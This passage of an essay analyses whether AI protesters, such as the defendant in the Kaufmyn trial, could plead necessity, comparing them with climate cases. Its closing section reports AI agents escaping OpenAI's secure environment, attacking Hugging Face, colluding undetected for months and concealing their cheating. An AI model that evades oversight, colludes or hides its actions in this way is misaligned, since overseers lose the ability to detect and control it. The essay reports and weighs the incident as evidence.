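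English juries have been more sympathetic. In 2008 one acquitted six Greenpeace activists who had tried to shut down the Kingsnorth coal power station. They argued, according to Ecolex's *The Kingsnorth Six Trial*, that stopping the plant for a day prevented greater damage to more valuable property. Lord Melchett's group used a similar defence in Norfolk. The Kingsnorth defence relies on established harm from emissions, so it doesn't need to appeal to precaution. English courts have since narrowed what such defendants may argue and imposed some long sentences.

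Juries can still acquit protesters. In July 2022, six doctors and nurses from Health for XR cracked windows at the London headquarters of the bank JP Morgan during an extreme heatwave. The judge withdrew all their legal defences, and the first jury could not agree. Doughty Street Chambers (2026) reported that a second jury unanimously acquitted all six in under four hours in February 2026. The verdict may reflect sympathy for medical staff, concern about the climate or dislike of banks. Later protesters might also be acquitted, but the verdict sets no rule they can rely on.

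### What AI protesters could not borrow

An AI protester who copied the Dunedin defence would have no equivalent of Bressler's figure. Scientists can estimate, with wide margins of error, how many deaths emissions cause through warming, but nobody can do the same for one more week of training an AI model. Some AI systems already do measurable harm, but most of these protesters don't give that as their reason for stopping frontier AI altogether. For extinction, they can use only the second of the climate movement's two arguments, which relies on precaution.

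Defendants in an AI case would lack the expert agreement that made the climate trials simpler. Lamperson could treat the threat as settled science, but a judge in an AI case would hear qualified experts contradict one another and might never consider whether the blockade was necessary.

The AI case could be easier to make in two respects. The climate victims in the Dunedin case were unidentified people who might die near the end of the century, whereas an AI catastrophe within five years would kill people who are alive now. The harm would also be much closer if the protesters' forecasts were right. But a court would want evidence of when the catastrophe would happen, which is one of the things AI researchers disagree about most.

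Both movements face the same remaining obstacles. AI companies, like the dairy company in New Zealand, are mostly doing what the law allows. Governments can stop them, and protesters can lawfully lobby for that, though a Washington jury might decide that lobbying had failed. Stronger evidence of danger would make it easier to show that a blockade was the lesser evil, but not that it would directly avert the catastrophe.

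## Precaution in protests against AI companies

In June 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired engineering teacher, of four offences for helping to chain OpenAI's doors shut. Like the climate protesters, Kaufmyn had planned to plead necessity. It is harder to tell whether she was acting on precaution, because AI protesters give several justifications, often in the same speech.

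### What the protesters claim

Some protesters say that AI will kill everyone, or very probably will. Morgan (2026), who profiled Stop AI, describes a banner reading "AI Will Kill Us All" and a chant of "Stop AI or We're All Gonna Die". Anyone who believes this does not need a precautionary argument for a halt, because ordinary expected-value weighing already favours one if extinction is likely. They do need evidence that it is likely, and the median researcher in the 2023 survey put the chance at only 5 per cent.

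Other statements claim only that a catastrophe is possible, and no other kind of claim is strictly precautionary. In a notice about a trial planned for January 2025 over earlier blockades, Stop AI argued that its members' actions were justified because OpenAI was building something that "could kill everyone". Futurism quoted Michaël Trazzi, an organiser with the group Stop the AI Race, as saying that AI able to improve itself "could be a danger to the human race".

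Protesters usually quote the companies to show that the threat is plausible. Trazzi added that the heads of the AI laboratories say the risk is real. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* reports that Kaufmyn cited a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the worst case is "lights out for all of us". A warning from someone who profits from a technology is better evidence than the same warning from an opponent, but it may also impress investors by making the product sound powerful. In Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI dismisses the companies' own risk ratings as marketing. Campaigners who dismiss the companies' reassuring statements as marketing but accept their alarming ones should explain why.

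Protesters also argue from consent, saying that the companies are violating people's rights now. During a hunger strike outside Anthropic, Stop AI co-founder Guido Reichstadter said that no company had a right to be "consciously endangering my life, my family's life, all of our lives" (Wilkins, *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*). The AI researcher David Krueger told Kaufmyn's supporters that the companies had "put a gun to all of our heads".

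The computer scientist Stuart Russell uses an image similar to the gun, accusing governments of letting companies play Russian roulette with everyone. Both images suggest a substantial probability. One bullet in a six-chambered revolver gives a chance of about 17 per cent, close to the mean estimate in the 2023 survey. The argument from consent does not depend on a probability that high.

Some complaints concern harm that AI is already doing. From jail, Kaufmyn blamed AI for surveillance, lost jobs and suicides, and also warned that it might kill everyone. In August 2026, police arrested 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours (Wilkins, 2026, *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*). The students were worried about jobs, water use and political influence (Khan, 2026, *AI Safety Protester Jailed*). Like the established harms of climate change,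 these complaints about present harm don't depend on the precautionary principle. But they are poor reasons to ban superintelligence in particular, since such a ban would leave today's surveillance systems running.

Stop AI deliberately broadened its message. Its leader, Matthew "Yakko" Hall, thought that people who get too scared "just kind of shut down". The broader message may attract more supporters, but it makes it harder to tell which harm a blockade is a precaution against, and so whether the remedy is proportionate.

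### PauseAI and Stop AI on breaking the law

PauseAI and Stop AI both fear extinction and want governments to stop the most dangerous development, but they disagree about whether to break the law. PauseAI's code of conduct forbids violence and requires members to obey the law. Reichstadter and Sam Kirchner met through PauseAI and wanted to use civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore of PauseAI US told Fortune (2026). The two men then founded Stop AI, which seeks a permanent international ban on AI that matches or surpasses human abilities. On its website, the group calls nonviolent resistance "the only answer".

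PauseAI's rule against breaking the law is easier to apply because members can usually find out what the law is. Stop AI allows actions such as chaining a door shut, so it has to decide for itself what goes too far.

In November 2025 Kirchner, one of Stop AI's founders, apparently abandoned non-violence. According to Morgan, he was unhappy with the group's softer message and walked out of a planning meeting, then came back later and asked for access to the group's money. When Hall refused, Kirchner hit him several times in the head and, by Hall's account, said that "the non-violence ship has sailed for me". Kirchner later apologised, but Stop AI expelled him, and he disappeared.

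A member of Stop AI then warned the police that Kirchner might be a danger to people at AI companies, and OpenAI locked down its offices. According to a report quoted by Techdirt, callers told police he had threatened to go to OpenAI's offices and "murder people", but Stop AI's members said they knew of no specific threat. It is still unclear whether he meant to hurt anyone. Stop AI publicized the episode and repeated its commitment to nonviolence, and PauseAI stressed that it had no connection with him.

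The call to the police was itself a sensible precaution. The caller could not know whether Kirchner was dangerous, the possible harm was grave, and a warning would do little damage compared with an attack. The call also enforced a limit that doesn't follow from the argument for disruption. At a vigil the following month, Stop AI's members prayed for the people who work at AI companies and called their lives sacred, which is a reason for nonviolence even if violence would work.

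Not everyone who fears extinction accepts this limit. In April 2026 police arrested a 20-year-old man over an attack on Altman's home, and Fortune (2026) reported that he had a manifesto warning of humanity's extinction. His alleged crime does not discredit the movement, but it gives protest groups a practical reason to explain why fear of extinction does not justify violence.

### The Kaufmyn trial

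On 22 February 2025, members of Stop AI chained and padlocked the front door of OpenAI's headquarters and sat down in front of it. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters that they were on private property and could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk. Kaufmyn and the others refused, so the police cited them and cut the chain. These details come from the San Francisco District Attorney's *JURY CONVICTS WOMAN OF TRESPASSING AND INTERFERING WITH BUSINESS AFTER CHAINING DOORS* (2026). The blockade took place on a Saturday, so it probably kept few people from their work.

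The defendants wanted Altman to testify. In November 2025 an investigator walked on stage during a public event and served him with a subpoena. Stop AI said the trial would be the first in which a jury considered whether AI threatened humanity with extinction. But the court quashed the subpoena in December. Altman's testimony might have helped to show that the danger was plausible, but he was very unlikely to have testified that chaining his company's door was necessary to avert it.

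Kaufmyn was the first member of Stop AI to stand trial in San Francisco. As the trial opened, she told Gazetteer SF that her lawyer, Rose Mishaan, would argue necessity. She expected the trial to last about ten days if the judge allowed that defence and less if he did not.

Neither the prosecutors' announcement nor the published accounts of the verdict make clear whether he did. The jurors did not accept that her fear justified breaking the law, according to *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), a report from the Israeli news site ynet. That could mean they considered necessity and rejected it, but it could also be a journalist's way of describing a guilty verdict.

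Judges can keep the necessity defence from a jury. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Necessity Ruling from Vol. 10* (2025) records a trial in which the judge ruled that necessity does not cover harm to animals. Some judges would also rather not hear arguments about the future of AI. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the judge in the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made clear that she did not want a debate over AI's dangers.

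The San Francisco District Attorney announced on 9 June 2026 that the jury had found Kaufmyn guilty of interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with a business, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Mishaan told Gazetteer SF that Judge Michael Begert had dismissed the first of these charges because of First Amendment free-speech concerns. Kaufmyn received a 14-day sentence, of which she had to serve seven days, starting on 14 August. She also had to obey a stay-away order, which Mishaan planned to challenge.

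A 69-year-old woman may be the first person jailed for protesting against AI. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, who called her trial farcical because she was going to jail while AI executives who admit that their products might cause extinction were not. His complaint about whom the law restrains is fair, but it is a reason to regulate the executives and does not establish that the blockade was necessary.

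### Testing the blockade against California's instruction

California's standard jury instruction on necessity is called CALCRIM 3403. To succeed, Kaufmyn would have had to prove that all of the following were more likely true than not:

1. She acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to herself or someone else.
2. She had no adequate legal alternative.
3. Her acts did not create a greater danger than the one they avoided.
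4. She actually believed that the acts were necessary to prevent the harm.
5. A reasonable person would also have believed this in the circumstances.
6. She did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

The instruction leaves some room for precaution, because Kaufmyn would not have had to prove that extinction itself was more likely than not. Someone who smells gas, for example, may reasonably break a neighbour's window even if an explosion is unlikely.

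The word "emergency" leaves much less room for precaution. Stop AI's members have claimed a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives", as quoted in KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*. But nothing known about OpenAI made 22 February more dangerous than the day before. The group had been blocking the company's doors since the previous September, so on its own view the emergency had already lasted five months. Emergencies can last that long, as a siege does, but a long one leaves more time for lawful action. Kaufmyn would have had one advantage over the Canadian climate protesters, because California courts accept that people who plead necessity may have had time to weigh their options, so having made a choice would not have ruled out her defence.

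The requirement of no legal alternative is also hard to meet, because the police had offered to let her protest on the sidewalk a few feet away. If the purpose of the blockade was publicity, a sidewalk protest could also have achieved it, though it would have attracted fewer cameras. If the purpose was to stop OpenAI's work, neither a sidewalk protest nor the chain was adequate.

A defendant might say that every other lawful route is closed. Lawyers consulted for Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* doubted that anyone could sue to prevent an AI disaster, but lobbying remains possible. Leahy says that most people he talks to in Congress have not heard about the danger and are often very concerned once they have. If he is right, lawful persuasion has barely begun. Kaufmyn could answer, as Brownlee might, that persuasion would still work too slowly, but then she would need evidence of how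 much time was left.

A court that accepted that AI could cause extinction would easily find the blockade the lesser harm. Chaining the door was riskier than sitting in front of it, though, because a locked door can trap people in a fire, whereas seated protesters could have got up to let people out.

Kaufmyn's fear of AI seems sincere, but she would have had to believe that the blockade was necessary to prevent the harm. Holdo reports that her stated aim was to "sound the alarm", which she could have done without thinking that the blockade was needed to save anyone. Her best answer would be that publicity was the only realistic way to bring about a halt.

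She would then have had to show that a reasonable person would agree. A reasonable person could fear an AI catastrophe, since so many researchers are worried. She would have found it much harder to show that the same person would think it necessary to chain an office door on a Saturday. Expert testimony about AI could support the fear, but evidence about how protest changes policy would matter more for showing necessity, and that evidence is mixed.

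Kaufmyn would easily have met the last requirement, since she did not help to create the danger. An engineer who spent years building frontier AI before blocking the door might find it harder to meet.

Her defence required an emergency, a lack of alternatives and a reasonable belief that the blockade was necessary. It would probably have failed on all three, and failing any one would have been enough to defeat it.

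### The arrests at Anthropic and the debate that followed

On 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, police arrested the four people who blocked its lobby doors. Katsuyama (2026), in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco*, reported that AI researchers were among the demonstrators. If the four pleaded necessity, prosecutors could say that they picked the date for publicity, as the judge found in the Dunedin coal train case. The protesters might reply that the listing would give Anthropic more money to build dangerous systems, but blocking a lobby does not stop anyone from buying shares.

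The rally outside called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that can build more capable ones, a narrower demand than Stop AI's permanent ban. Tadepalli (2026), in *The pro-Anthropic protest*, praised the turnout but thought the protesters were far too friendly to the company. One sign read "You said you wouldn't push the frontier", and a speaker who had shouted "shut it down!" quickly explained that this meant only self-improvement. Tadepalli feared that reporters would see the protest as a family squabble and miss its urgency.

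The speaker's correction may have been poor rhetoric, but it was good precautionary reasoning. If self-improvement is the main danger, banning it is more proportionate than banning all frontier AI, and would be easier to defend to people who want the benefits of existing systems. Tadepalli's point is about persuasion, and a movement can make a limited demand without sounding apologetic.

By early December the movement was debating whether to take more drastic measures. Pho reported on 2 December that Elliot Callender, aged 22, was on the tenth day of a hunger strike outside Anthropic. According to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), Callender wanted the company to stop developing AI and spend at least 80 per cent of its cash and revenue on lobbying for a treaty. A hunger strike can be very dangerous, but the physical danger is to someone who has chosen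 it. It is therefore more consistent than a blockade with the complaint that AI companies endanger people without asking them.

Holdo, a political scientist, argues for more disruption without relying on precaution. He says that citizens may have a responsibility to disrupt, and cites the theorist Clarissa Hayward's view that disruptive protest forces people to confront what they have preferred to ignore. This is a good reason to interrupt public complacency about AI, and it doesn't require an estimate of the danger. But Holdo goes too far in suggesting that scholars of democracy have never seriously disagreed on the matter. They may agree that democracies need protest, but they disagree about coercion. García Gibson, for example, objects to unlawful influence.

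### Misbehaving AI agents as evidence

The people arrested in November could cite evidence that wasn't available when Kaufmyn sat down in front of OpenAI's door. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from a secure environment at OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Leahy told Democracy Now! that a swarm of them had worked together inside OpenAI's network for months without anyone noticing. The Information reported in August that an independent investigation had found that hundreds of OpenAI agents took part in the attack and tried to conceal their cheating.

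The escape makes the threat more realistic. Many accounts of an AI catastrophe include systems that evade their overseers, cooperate with one another and hide what they are doing, all of which sceptics could once call speculation. The delay in noticing the escape is especially important for precaution, because waiting for clear warning signs works only if somebody sees them in time. KQED reported that the escape had slipped past California's AI law, which supports the protesters' claim that existing rules are inadequate.

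The evidence for extinction is weaker. Leahy, who wants governments to make building superintelligence a crime, accepts that the damage was very small. Agents that cheat at a task and cover it up are unreliable, but they do not necessarily seek power, and they may be far from able to keep it against human resistance. Past derailments helped the Spokane protester show that an oil train might crash in the city. The OpenAI incident similarly helps show that agents may escape again, but much more would have to happen for an escape to kill everyone.

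The less likely the incident would be if AI were safe, the more it should raise a protester's estimate of the danger. Suppose a protester put the chance that AI is dangerous at 10 per cent before the incident, and thinks such an incident is three times as likely if AI is dangerous as if it is safe. The estimate should then rise to 25 per cent. In the four-state example, this lowers the chance of being decisive that the blockade needs to break even from one in 100,000 to one in 250,000. Maximin ignores probabilities, so under that rule the incident makes no difference to whether the blockade is justified.

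The incident shows that AI agents can already break into other companies' systems, so further break-ins may be imminent, but it does not show that extinction is. A protester who pleaded necessity because of the break-ins would have a better claim to an emergency than one who cited extinction. But the harm would be far smaller, and blocking a lobby would not stop agents running on computers somewhere else.

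The same news makes lawful protest more promising. Khan reports that Senator Bernie Sanders urged OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to pause AI development, citing recent incidents among other dangers, and that more than 13,000 researchers and technology workers called for international coordination to slow development. Protesters can cite the escaped agents as evidence of the danger, but the more seriously politicians take that evidence, the harder it is to argue that only a blockade will make them listen.
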